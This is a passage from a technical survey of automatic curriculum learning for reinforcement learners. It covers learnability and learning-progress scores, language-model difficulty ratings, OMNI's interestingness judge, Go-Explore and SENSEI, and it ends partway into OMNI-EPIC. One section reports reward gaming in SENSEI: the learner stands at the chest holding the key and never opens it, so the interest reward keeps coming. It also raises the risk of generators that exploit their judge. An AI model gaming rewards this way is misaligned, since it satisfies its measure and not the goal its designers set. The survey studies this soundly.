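The learnability score still has a good argument behind it, at least for learners trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method that compares several attempts at the same task. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group of attempts, a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a failure has one of −√(p/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the average size of the advantage:

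E|A| = 2√(p(1 − p))

This is twice the square root of the learnability score. It is largest at p = 0.5, which is why *Learning on the Job* (2025) recommends tasks near that rate. The square root makes the curve flat, so a task with p = 0.1 still gives 60% of the maximum signal. In practice groups are small, and the more common problem at p = 0.1 is that every attempt fails, which happens 43% of the time with eight attempts. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher model adjusts the size of the hints given to a small language model learning mathematics. In one block of 2,560 problems with eight attempts each, the student failed every attempt on 575 problems and passed every attempt on 156, so it learned nothing from 28.6% of the problems. Earlier, when the teacher enlarged the hints on problems the student had failed on every attempt, the student solved 55 to 60% of them at least once the next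 time.

The coin flip produces the largest advantages, but they push the policy in random directions, so a large training signal does not guarantee progress.

Rutherford and colleagues compared the learnability score with two common estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task. They ran a trained policy on random levels and collected 2,500 whose success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One estimate, based on the highest return seen, did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. The other correlated weakly with learnability, but with so much scatter that mastered levels often scored high. A learner trained on curricula built from these estimates therefore spends much of its time on levels it can already do. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the learner's predictions of its return, which both estimates use, are poor when it sees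 only part of its surroundings.

Their alternative runs the current policy on several thousand random levels, keeps those with the highest p(1 − p), and trains on a mix of these and random levels. It outperformed the regret-based methods in four environments, but it required extra test runs. Regret itself worked well where they could calculate it, so the problem was in the estimates. Tasks decided by chance probably did little harm here, because an intermediate success rate on a level with a fixed layout usually means the policy is unreliable. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses the same score to choose which levels to replay and develop.

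Scores also have to be updated during training. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) trained two language models on mathematics and tested a filter that kept only problems with success rates of 10–90%, measured once before training. In four of six settings, the filter gave slightly lower final accuracy than no filtering. A method that kept adjusting the difficulty to hold average success near one half beat the better of the two by 0.7 to 3.2 percentage points in all six settings, though each result comes from a single run. A problem that is too hard at the start of training may be suitable a few hours later, but a filter applied only once will already have removed it.

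### Measuring progress from noisy results

Learning progress avoids the coin-flip problem only if the curriculum can measure it accurately. Twenty attempts at the coin flip give a success rate with a standard deviation of 0.11, so two such measurements differ by about 0.13 on average, which is more than the real progress of 0.10 on the improving task.

Comparing results that lie further apart in time reduces the noise but blurs recent changes. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out the trade-off. If σ² is the variance of a single result, n the number of results in each measurement, Δt the time between them and μ″ the curvature of the true success curve, the expected squared error is approximately

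2σ²/(nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²

and the best interval is Δt = (8σ²/(n(μ″)²))^¼. Because of the fourth root, extra attempts shorten the best interval only slowly. Each measurement needs sixteen times as many of them before the best interval is half as long.

Kanitscheider and colleagues also wanted early progress to count for more, since they cared about learning many tasks and not about perfecting a few. Before subtracting, they pass both averages through a reweighting function:

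f(p) = (1 − θ)p / (p + θ(1 − 2p)), with θ = 0.1

learning progress = |f(p_fast) − f(p_slow)|

The function rises steeply near zero and flattens out later, so a move from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as 0.19, while a move from 0.6 to 0.7 counts as 0.02. This also shrinks the random variation of a coin flip, because a swing from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as only 0.07. However, it makes the score more sensitive to luck on tasks the learner almost never solves. If a few chance successes lift the fast average from 0 to 0.05, the score is 0.32.

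The reweighting puts easy tasks at a disadvantage at the start of training. A random player in Crafter collects wood in 24.4% of episodes, so an untrained policy already appears to be some way up the curve. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this in OMNI by measuring success relative to random play:

p_norm = (p_measured − p_random) / (1 − p_random)

If the learner's success rate on collecting wood goes from 24.4% to 40%, the reweighted progress is 0.11 without the correction and 0.70 with it. In ten runs of 30 million steps each in the paper's version of Crafter, the corrected curriculum reached a higher average success rate and learned more tasks, and both differences were statistically significant. A learner that does worse than random gets a negative p_norm, which an implementation should set to zero because f divides by zero at −0.125.

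Kanitscheider and colleagues turn scores into a curriculum by standardising them and applying an S-shaped curve, so that about 90% of practice goes to the top-scoring fifth of tasks. The rest goes to the other tasks so that they can still be monitored.

They tested the result in Minecraft with a policy that worked from screen images and had five minutes to obtain one of 107 named items. They counted an item as learned once the success rate passed 5%. With tasks drawn at random, the policy learned 17 items. A bonus for picking up any item new to the episode raised this to 43, and limiting the bonus to items the policy could not yet reliably obtain raised it to about 70. Adding the learning-progress curriculum raised it to 82, so most of the improvement came from the bonus. Each figure is from one run, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, but they found little variation between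 runs.

When the curriculum counted only improvements in success rate, the learner reached 79 items but kept forgetting how to obtain them. As the learner got better at collecting saplings, the curriculum sent it to the surface more often, where it improved at other tasks and was then given still more surface practice. Meanwhile, it forgot how to mine. Using the absolute value of the change prevented this cycle, because the curriculum assigned more underground practice as soon as success rates there fell.

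### Predicting progress on goals never tried

Keeping two averages per task works for 107 items but not when a language model can phrase millions of goals, because the learner will attempt most of them once or never. One remedy is to use experience with each goal to update the estimates for similar goals.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, do this with a learned predictor. Their learner is itself a small language model, with 248 million parameters, which reinforcement learning trains to act in a text game. A second copy of the model reads a goal and the starting situation, and predicts the learner's probability of success, C(g). Recent successes and failures serve as its training data. The system also stores earlier versions of the predictor's weights, so it can ask what the predictor would have estimated some time ago. The estimated progress is the difference:

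progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

This works for any goal that can be written down, including one the learner has never attempted. If the learner has been getting better at growing one plant, the estimate for growing another rises too.

The test game, Little-Zoo, has objects to grasp, plants to grow with water, and animals to feed. 80% of the goals were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water, and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. The experiments used 25,000 goals and over 500,000 episodes, in eight runs. Among methods not given hand-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. A method given the true categories learned faster, mainly because it could set aside all the impossible goals as a single group.

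MAGELLAN's predicted success rate on goals kept out of training was off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and 0.09 for one that used hand-made categories. The method with the 0.53 error is a weak baseline, because it predicts zero for any goal it has no record of. MAGELLAN's error was 0.01 on grasping goals but 0.30 on carnivore goals. It was least accurate on goals at the edge of the learner's ability, where a curriculum most needs accurate predictions.

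Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. When the learner was making progress on carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN generalised its estimates to the new carnivore goals, and practice continued with almost no interruption. When the learner had stopped improving on every goal, MAGELLAN didn't help, because there was no progress to generalise from. The researchers advise against extending the results to open-ended learning in the real world.

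### Can a language model judge the difficulty?

Asking a language model how hard each task is would take less work than measuring the difficulty. Several groups have tested such estimates, mostly on exam questions and programming problems. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model orders the tasks perfectly and 0 if its order is no better than chance.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked over 20 models to rate the difficulty of questions that real students had already answered. The average rank correlation with the students' results was 0.28, with 0.41 for school mathematics and 0.13 for medical licensing questions. Stronger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 scored 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44. The models' ratings clustered towards the easy end, and they may have been poor at simulating someone who doesn't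 know the answer. Telling a model to think like a weak student had erratic effects, but averaging ratings from several such roles raised the average correlation to 0.35. The models' predictions of their own mistakes were also close to chance.

These figures may well be optimistic for a game like Crafter, because a half-trained policy is a more unusual learner than a medical student. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* provides the closest comparison with an actual learner. GPT-4o rated mathematics problems from 1 to 5, and its ratings had a Pearson correlation of −0.32 with the success rate of a model attempting them. Labels based on the standards of a competition mathematics community had a similar correlation, −0.34. Correlations of this size account for about a tenth of the variation in success. Even so, a curriculum based on GPT-4o's ratings beat training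 without a curriculum, and one based on measured success rates beat both.

A proposer can also rate a task it wrote as easier or harder than it intended. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), when GPT-4o wrote programming problems that were meant to be hard, it almost always classed them as medium.

Predicting difficulty statistically from a task's text works somewhat better, but not as well as some published figures suggest. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) collected results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks for language-model agents. They had a language model reason through each task in writing, measured how uncertain other models were about each next word, and combined this with other features to predict difficulty. The predictions had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.40 for new tasks from benchmarks used to train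 the predictor, and 0.23 for tasks from other benchmarks.

They also show that AUC, a popular score for such predictors, is misleading. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Strong agents succeed more often whatever the task, so a predictor that assigns every task the same difficulty still scores 0.715, compared with 0.937 for one given the true difficulties. The same caution applies to methods such as *Agent psychometrics* (2026), which predicts whether a particular agent will solve a particular coding task from features of both. A high AUC there may come largely from knowing which agent is stronger, which doesn't help in designing a curriculum for a single learner.

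Such a rating is most useful to a builder as a starting value. *Learning on the Job*, for example, starts with an estimate of each task's difficulty and updates it as the learner's results come in.

### Why the biggest immediate gain can be the wrong choice

Even a perfect measure of learning progress can choose badly. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, set out what the best choice would have to take into account. Let w(m) be the importance of task m, and let Δ(m′ | m) be the expected immediate change in success on task m′ after practising m. The best task to practise is the one that maximises

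w(m) · Δ(m | m) + Σ w(m′) · Δ(m′ | m) + F(m)

where the sum covers all other tasks, and F(m) is the weighted progress over the rest of training, assuming that every later choice is also the best one. A learning-progress curriculum looks only at Δ(m | m), and estimates even that from past results. Pappalardo and colleagues show that this is sure to find the best task if three conditions hold together.

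Scoring tasks by the learner's progress assumes that all tasks matter equally. If the goal is to mine a diamond, progress on saplings has no value of its own. When it is known how much each task matters, the curriculum can weight the task's progress accordingly. But in this example, weighting alone gives every task except the diamond a score of zero, including making the pickaxe needed to mine it.

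Another assumption, that practising one task has no immediate effect on the others, is rarely true when a single neural network handles every skill. Practice at collecting 32 pieces of wood will probably help with collecting 64. Practice can also do harm, as when practising sapling tasks made the Minecraft learner lose its mining skills.

The remaining condition is that practising a task does not change what the learner can gain from later practice. Suppose an hour of training would raise the success rate on "collect a sapling" from 60% to 70%, or on "place a table" from 5% to 10%. The sapling has the larger gain, but every pickaxe requires a table, so learning to place one makes a whole branch of later tasks possible. The reweighting function would select the table here, but only because its success rate is low, so it would also select a task with the same success rate that no later task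 depends on.

### Asking which tasks help which

Their remedy uses a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to produce two maps before training begins, rather than to rate difficulty. The model works from descriptions of the game, the learner and 256 goals in Craftax, the harder successor to Crafter.

For the map of connections, the model judges for every ordered pair of goals whether learning one would help the learner with the other, either straight away or by making later practice more productive. The prompt warns it that a prerequisite in the game is evidence of this but does not settle the matter. It goes through all the pairs five times, with the goals in a different order each time, and the strength C of a connection is the fraction of rounds in which it said yes. The downstream potential of a goal m is then

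D(m) = Σ w(t) · max[0.3^L · C₁ · … · C_L]

The sum is over goals t that the learner has not yet mastered, and the maximum is over paths of L = 1 or 2 connections from m to t. A direct connection found in all five rounds contributes 0.3, and a two-step path with strengths 1 and 0.8 contributes 0.072. Each task's practice weight is the square root of its measured learning progress, times the sum of its importance and downstream potential, which are first put on a similar scale.

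The feasibility map is for goals the learner has never achieved. For each goal, the language model either judges that an untrained policy could start on it or names up to three other goals the learner should achieve first. The feasibility score is the learner's average success rate on those prerequisite goals. For example, if the model names only "32 wood" as a prerequisite for "64 wood", and the learner achieves "32 wood" in 70% of episodes, then "64 wood" scores 0.7 and becomes a candidate before the learner has ever achieved it. This works around the blind spot in the fourth row of the table. The full method allocates 80% of practice by learning progress and downstream potential, 10% by feasibility, and 10% at random.

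The language model never receives the learner's results, so the loop is not closed in the sense used so far. Instead, formulas combine the model's fixed judgments with the learner's measured success rates.

### Results in Craftax

Pappalardo and colleagues first assigned all the importance to one target goal and trained a policy from random weights for 1.5 billion steps, five times per method. With the language model's maps, average success was 44% on reaching the Dungeon, 17% on holding 64 pieces of wood and 79% on placing a furnace. With learning progress alone, it was 2%, 0% and 0%. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the method with the maps reached it sooner. Policies that practised only the target scored zero on all four.

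The comparison puts plain learning progress at a disadvantage, because it cannot rank auxiliary goals when only the target has any weight. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore also ran it with half the weight spread over the other 255 goals. It then learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still more slowly than the full method. It got worse at reaching the Dungeon and still never achieved the wood or furnace goals, which makes the full method's advantage more convincing.

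The sizes of the gains are less certain. Pappalardo and colleagues started with six targets and dropped two on which no method had succeeded in a trial run. They then counted the trial runs among the five runs. Results also varied widely between runs, and the 44% for the Dungeon had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Tripling the weight on downstream potential, or cutting it to 0.3, lowered the 44% to about 25%, still well above 2%.

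Most of the benefit came from the map of connections. Without it, no method had any success on wood or the furnace by the end of training. With feasibility, the first successes came earlier on some targets but later on the furnace.

To test whether the content of the map of connections matters, Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the names of its goals, so that the connections no longer matched the language model's judgments. They left the map's shape and the feasibility map unchanged. Some of the benefit remained. In the successful shuffled runs, they found that the shuffle had happened to give high potential to a useful stepping stone, such as approaching the ladder for the Dungeon or getting a wooden pickaxe for the furnace. The method can evidently still help when the map has many errors, as long as a few of the right goals have high potential. The headline results with the real map are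 therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the language model knows in detail how the learner's skills transfer.

With all 256 goals equally important, there was much less to gain. Learning progress, with or without the maps, beat both choosing goals at random and choosing goals with success rates between 0.1 and 0.9. The maps sped up early learning, but after three billion steps the two versions had similar success rates, and about 94% of the goals that either version achieved were achieved by both.

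The difference lasted only when the learner could reuse its own skills. In this variant, the policy can choose, as an action, to pursue another goal for 32 steps before returning to its assigned one, provided it already succeeds at that other goal at least a third of the time. Average success across the whole set of goals was then 31.3% with the maps and 25.5% without, and the share of goals achieved at least once in testing was 41.3% and 31.6%, respectively. The ordinary learner had averaged about 13% with the same maps, so reusing skills seems to have raised success more than the choice of curriculum did.

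## Judging which learnable tasks are worth learning: OMNI

A learner in Crafter that can collect one piece of wood can soon learn to collect two, then three, then ten. Its success rate rises on each of these tasks in turn, so a learning-progress curriculum keeps assigning them, and the learner keeps gathering wood when it could be learning to make a pickaxe. Measuring progress more accurately would not help, because the progress is real and there are endless such variants.

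Zhang and colleagues built OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) to remove these tasks. It keeps the learning-progress curriculum and adds a language model that judges whether each task is interesting (roughly, new and worth learning). They call the language model a model of interestingness.

### The argument for asking a language model

The case for OMNI rests on the claims that formulas fail to capture what makes a task interesting, and that language models learn the judgement the formulas miss from people's writing about what interests them.

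The argument also holds only if what people find interesting is roughly what the learner should practise next. Zhang and colleagues support this with the examples of children, who pick up skills through play without meaning to, and scientists, whose exploration of new areas often proves useful later.

The claim about writing is the safest of these, but people write for other people. Someone writing a game guide assumes that readers already know "gather" and "collect" mean the same thing, but a policy with random weights has not learned this. The other claims need experiments, and OMNI's experiments test some of them better than others.

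### From a prompt to a practice schedule

In Crafter, the judge was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The prompt describes GPT-3 as a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible. It lists the tasks the player does well and instructs GPT-3 to label each of the others True (interesting) or False (boring). Three worked examples come before the tasks to be judged. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the answers label collecting one, two or three pieces as False and making a stone sword as True.

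OMNI sorts the whole task list by repeating two steps:

1. It takes the unsorted task with the highest success rate and puts it in the interesting set.
2. It presents the interesting set to GPT-3 as the tasks the player does well, and GPT-3 picks out the boring ones among the rest.

If "collect wood" has the highest success rate, it enters the interesting set first, and GPT-3 then marks "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring. The next task to enter might be "place table". The procedure keeps one representative of each group of similar tasks, so "interesting" here means little more than "different in kind from the tasks already chosen".

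OMNI then multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose that learning progress alone would divide practice among five tasks as follows.

| Task | Share by learning progress | Verdict | After multiplying | Share in OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect 2 wood | 30% | boring | 0.0003 | 0.15% |
| Collect 3 wood | 30% | boring | 0.0003 | 0.15% |
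| Collect 4 wood | 20% | boring | 0.0002 | 0.10% |
| Place table | 15% | interesting | 0.15 | 74.7% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 5% | interesting | 0.05 | 24.9% |

The repeats fall from 80% of practice to 0.4%. The table still gets three times as much practice as the pickaxe, because learning progress still determines how practice is divided among the interesting tasks. The factor is so small that wrongly judging a task uninteresting practically removes it from the curriculum. However, OMNI sorts the tasks again at regular intervals during training, and its judgment of a task can change as the success rates change.

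### Fifteen interesting tasks among 1,128

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues simplified Crafter by removing hunger and enemies. They kept 15 tasks from the original game as the interesting ones. They then added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as "collect 7 coal", and 1,023 impossible tasks, on which the learner's success rate was zero by definition. With uniform sampling, the learner therefore spends 91% of its practice on tasks from which it can learn nothing.

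The OMNI paper also tests the method in BabyAI, a small grid of rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Each task is a sequence of one to five instructions of four types: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. That gives 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,364 tasks. GPT-4 judged which tasks were worth learning.

Each method had ten runs of 100 million steps in each game. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20%. The table gives medians.

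| Curriculum | Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, average success on interesting tasks | BabyAI, tasks learned (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 | 4 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% | 4 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% | 8 |

The differences between the methods were statistically significant in both games, but in BabyAI all three learners had average success rates below 1% over the full set of tasks.

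Zhang and colleagues chose which Crafter tasks counted as boring, so a higher score on the "interesting" ones could simply reflect their choice. But OMNI's learner also did better on the boring tasks, which were repeats of interesting ones, and this largely answers the objection. Subtracting the interesting tasks from the total for all tasks leaves about 68 repeats that it could do, compared with 46 for learning progress, although OMNI had given the repeats almost no practice. A policy that has learned to make a stone pickaxe can evidently often make a second one, so practising different skills was the better way to learn even the boring tasks.

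It is less clear that this required a language model. Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with an "oracle", a rule they wrote by hand that gives the 15 chosen tasks full weight and every other task a weight of 0.001. OMNI did about as well as the oracle, and nearly all the differences between them were statistically insignificant. They conclude that language models capture key aspects of what people find interesting. But nobody surveyed people about these tasks, and the worked examples in the prompt illustrate the same rule the oracle uses, that repeats of a known task are boring. The Crafter result shows that GPT-3 could pick up this rule from three examples.

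BabyAI's oracle is even simpler and favours the four tasks with a single instruction. Those tasks are sensible building blocks for a beginner, but the rule selects them more for being easy than for being interesting.

### Compounds and synonyms

Both oracles are one-line formulas, which seems to count against the claim that interest is hard to capture in a formula. Zhang and colleagues reply that hand-written rules will not always be feasible in more complex domains. They also tested a general-purpose formula that needs no knowledge of the game. It embeds each task description, clusters the embeddings, and treats a task as boring if it falls in the same cluster as a task already chosen.

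When numerical repeats were the only boring tasks, this formula did as well as GPT-3. It did significantly worse after Zhang and colleagues added 105 compound tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". An embedding model treats a long compound sentence as novel, but "collect coal" as similar to "collect wood". GPT-3 could compare the tasks by what they required. In runs of 30 million steps with the compounds included, OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress and 101 for the oracle. This is the paper's best evidence for using a language model, though a program that split each description at the word "and" would probably have identified the compounds too.

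Another experiment tested whether human judgments of what is interesting suit the learner. Zhang and colleagues added tasks that differed only in their wording, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 marked the synonyms as boring, as most people would. But this learner received each task as a set of unrelated word codes, so it had to learn by practice that the two phrases meant the same thing. Across all tasks, OMNI lost its advantage over learning progress, learning 307 tasks against 302, while the oracle learned 389. When the prompt explained that the learner had no prior knowledge of language, GPT-3 marked the synonyms as interesting and OMNI learned 393 tasks.

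The fix took only a few words, but Zhang and colleagues traced the problem by comparing OMNI with the oracle, and an open-ended world has no oracle. They also showed GPT-3 and GPT-4 the learner's success rates on pairs of synonyms. Both models inferred the problem from these rates and revised their verdicts, which suggests that a judge should receive detailed results as well as a list of mastered tasks. This preliminary test checked only the models' answers and did not involve training a learner.

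### GPT-4 in a kitchen

A fixed list of tasks only approximates open-endedness, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulated 3D kitchen. They gave it the tasks the learner completed more than 60% of the time and those the learner had tried but could not yet do, and it suggested three more that should be both learnable and interesting. GPT-4 also wrote each task as a sequence of conditions on the state of the kitchen, which the system could check automatically. Picking up the knife, for example, required the knife to be visible and then in the agent's hand. The learning-progress curriculum divided practice among the growing set of tasks.

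After a million steps, OMNI's learner had learned a median of 13 tasks across ten runs, with success above 60%. A learner with a learning-progress curriculum over random tasks learned 2, and one with uniform sampling learned none.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of interestingness. The two baselines received random sequences of up to ten kitchen states. One sequence involved breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and cutting up some bread. At a similar stage, GPT-4 suggested tasks such as finding the coffee machine. Its tasks were shorter and made more sense, and it could adjust them to the learner's results. Any of these advantages could explain the difference, even if GPT-4 had no sense of what is interesting.

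The scoring adds to the problem, because Zhang and colleagues tested each learner only on tasks that its own curriculum had sampled. A proposer that suggests easy tasks therefore gives its learner an easier test. A fairer experiment would test all the learners on the same tasks. It would also include a proposer with the same prompt minus the request for interesting tasks, and random tasks of only one or two states. The kitchen experiment shows that GPT-4 can supply a beginner with tasks it can learn, which is useful, but it doesn't show that asking for interesting tasks helps.

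### Do people and models find the same things interesting?

Researchers have since compared models' judgements with people's directly, though in domains other than practice tasks for a learner. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 language models to rate how interesting they found problems from school mathematics competitions. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's ratings account for. R² ranged from 0.48 to 0.78 across the models, compared with 0.72 between two halves of the human group. These figures probably overstate how closely the models match people, because the set had only 18 problems and one of them, a control, was the sum 28 + 13, which almost any judge would rank low.

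For the average person, ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related (R² of 0.47), but for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, R² was 0.9 or higher. These models' interest ratings may therefore largely reflect difficulty, in which case they would add little to a curriculum that already measures it.

Agreement also fell sharply when language models wrote the problems. The correlation between the best model's ratings and people's was only 0.34, down from about 0.69 (an R² of 0.48), and was not statistically significant. The lower figure is probably the relevant one for a loop like the one in the kitchen, where a language model writes the tasks.

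The form of the question also matters. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) showed people and GPT-4o 1,000 photographs and asked whether each was interesting. Both said yes to nearly all of them, so the answers didn't help to choose between photographs. They then asked which of two photographs was more interesting. In 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose the second image in both orders. On the remaining pairs, it agreed with the majority of people 66% of the time (guessing would give 50%), rising to 74% where at least four of five people agreed. OMNI also asks for a yes or no, but it gives the model a list of known tasks to compare with.

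Zhang and colleagues expected OMNI to improve as language models did. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, found no such steady trend for judgements of fun. They used 121 new board games, mostly variants of noughts and crosses, and compared the models' judgements with those of people who had read the rules but not played. Models that reasoned before answering were closer to people's judgements than models that did not, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently closer than less advanced ones. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so models from late 2026 could behave differently.

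Work on board games also weakens the claim about formulas. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) predicted people's ratings of fun from features of simulated play. These features fitted the ratings better than most language models' answers did, though OpenAI's o1 was a partial exception. A formula can therefore capture much of what people enjoy in a domain small enough to simulate.

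The most recent evidence concerns research, where judging what is worth pursuing comes closest to Zhang and colleagues' long-term aim. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers that researchers published in 2026. They used the similarity among the 2026 papers as a baseline. The proposals' similarity to those papers was 26% of the baseline for cited literature and 18% for ideas. The agents often picked the same problems as researchers but rarely the same approaches.

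Experts who did not know which texts came from models gave the lowest ratings to the proposals with a low match, although a proposal unlike any human paper could in principle be an overlooked opportunity. Part of the gap must come from differences in information, because the human authors could react to events in 2026 and the agents could not.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate the same 2,000 research ideas. They trained a separate predictor on each rater's scores and tested how well it predicted which of two ideas a given rater preferred. A predictor trained on one researcher's ratings correctly predicted the other's preferences 75% of the time. Predictors trained on the language models' ratings correctly predicted the two researchers' preferences only 46 to 67% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers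 gave each idea one overall rating, while the models scored several criteria separately. Two people are also too few to show how much researchers in general agree.

Together, these studies support a modest version of OMNI's claim. Models can recognise what most people would find dull or repetitive, which was all the Crafter experiments required. Their finer judgements are much less reliable, particularly about ideas and problems that models wrote.

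### Choosing where to explore

The same kind of judgement can direct exploration within a single task. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) adapts Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations an agent has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. In the original, designers had to write rules for each game to identify new or promising situations. Intelligent Go-Explore replaces these rules with GPT-4, which chooses the situation to return to, picks the actions, and decides whether each new situation is "interestingly new" and worth storing.

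They then replaced one decision at a time with a random choice, except for the storage decision, which they replaced with keeping everything. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in an arithmetic puzzle, a BabyAI task and a text-based cooking game.

| Version | Arithmetic | BabyAI | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all decisions | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| Stores every situation | 93 | 64 | 64 |
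| Returns to random situations | 96 | 48 | 76 |
| Takes random actions | 68 | 24 | 0 |

Judging what was worth storing seems to have helped, but with 25 runs per game, the margins of error in the last two columns are mostly 10 to 20 points. The choice of actions mattered most, which reflects skill at the game more than a sense of interest. GPT-4 also knew the goal, and the prompt defined an interesting situation partly by its relevance to that goal. In a maze where only this system found the coin, GPT-4 kept returning to rooms with untried exits and dropped the exhausted ones, a search that a short program could do. The system doesn't learn from practice, so the results show better search but not whether interest helps a learner acquire skills.

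### When interest becomes the target

Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, went further by rewarding the learner for reaching interesting situations. GPT-4 chose the more interesting image in each of many pairs from an earlier round of exploration, and they trained a small network on its choices to score how interesting any image was. The learner received this score as a reward while it explored, along with a reward for uncertainty, which was high where several learned predictors disagreed about what would happen next. The uncertainty reward counted for more in interesting situations, so that the learner would try something new once it reached them.

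In two dungeon tasks, this learner used keys, doors and chests more often than a learner rewarded only for uncertainty. On a simulated desk, a robot arm handled most of the objects more often with this approach than with two standard exploration methods, but each method was run only three times.

When Sancaktar and colleagues removed the uncertainty reward, the learner in one dungeon picked up the key, carried it to the chest and stayed there without opening it. Standing at the chest with the key had a high interest score, and opening the chest would have ended the episode and stopped the reward. GPT-4 reasonably judged the moment before a chest opens to be interesting, but its judgement became a bad guide once it was used as a reward, as Goodhart's law predicts.

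Zhang and colleagues had used the same law to criticize formulas for novelty and progress, and they accept that it also applies to their own judge. OMNI is better protected than SENSEI in one respect, because its learner is rewarded only for completing tasks, not for staying somewhere interesting. In the Crafter experiments, the task list was also fixed, so nothing in the system could adapt to GPT-3's blind spots.

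The danger grows when the tasks can change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a task generator trained to produce whatever the judge rates as interesting, which might end up producing tasks that only the judge rates that way. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that the problem could arise even without such training, because their models' ratings tracked people's poorly on model-written problems produced without it. The successor system, OMNI-EPIC, has a language model write the environments and adds a second interest check after generation, but a model makes that judgement too.

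Zhang and colleagues proposed open-endedness with human feedback as a remedy but did not test it. People would review what the judge currently labels interesting, and developers would train the judge further on those reviews, repeating the cycle as needed. The approach borrows from reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its behaviour.

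Later work on research ideas has tried parts of the remedy. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a judge on citations and used it to reward a model that proposes ideas. Citations provide human feedback on a huge scale without anyone having to rate ideas. But a citation count is itself a formula for interestingness, so it has the weakness OMNI was meant to avoid.

Gu and colleagues used individual ratings instead, and trained a small language model to write ideas that the predictor for a particular researcher would score highly. To prevent the small model from gaming the predictor, another model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, and separate checks took off points for invented findings or repackaged work. One researcher preferred the resulting ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17. Both results are close enough to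 an even split that they could be chance. Each researcher had rated 2,000 ideas beforehand, but Gu and colleagues collected no further ratings while the small model trained, so they did not test the repeated correction of the judge that Zhang and colleagues' remedy depends on.

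## Having the model write the environment and the reward: OMNI-EPIC

In the systems described so far, the language model proposed tasks within an existing environment. Voyager could propose tasks involving a pickaxe because Minecraft has pickaxes, and OMNI could propose tasks involving the coffee machine because the simulated kitchen had one. OMNI-EPIC also uses language models to write the environment. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code", and each task is a Python program with an English description.

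Such a program has to define things that a fixed game already provides. One function puts the robot and the objects in their starting positions. Another moves the world forward after each action, including anything that moves by itself. A third returns the reward for that step, a fourth decides whether the episode is over, and a fifth checks whether the robot has succeeded. Changing just one of them can change the task completely. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a robot, a ball and a moving target. If the robot is rewarded for hitting the target, it has to learn to shoot, but if any contact with the target is penalised, it learns to steer the ball around the target instead.

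### A sentence, a list of conditions or a program

A language model can write a task as a sentence, such as "cross the bridge to the far platform", in one call. But the bridge must already exist, and some other model, program or person has to judge whether the robot crossed it.

The task might be written as a list of conditions on the simulator's state, such as that the robot's horizontal position is within the edges of the far platform and its height is above the platform's surface. A program can check these conditions at every step with almost no computation. OMNI's kitchen tasks had this form. But conditions can't create a bridge either, and they can refer only to quantities that the simulator records.

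Written as full code, the task includes the bridge, the way it moves, and what the robot earns at each step.

| Format | What it can express | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Goals in a world that already exists | One model call, plus a judge of success | Items that don't exist, such as Voyager's copper sword; ambiguous quantities |
| State conditions | Combinations and sequences of things the simulator records | Slightly more to write, almost nothing to check | Conditions that hold without the intended act, such as old rotten flesh counting as a killed zombie |
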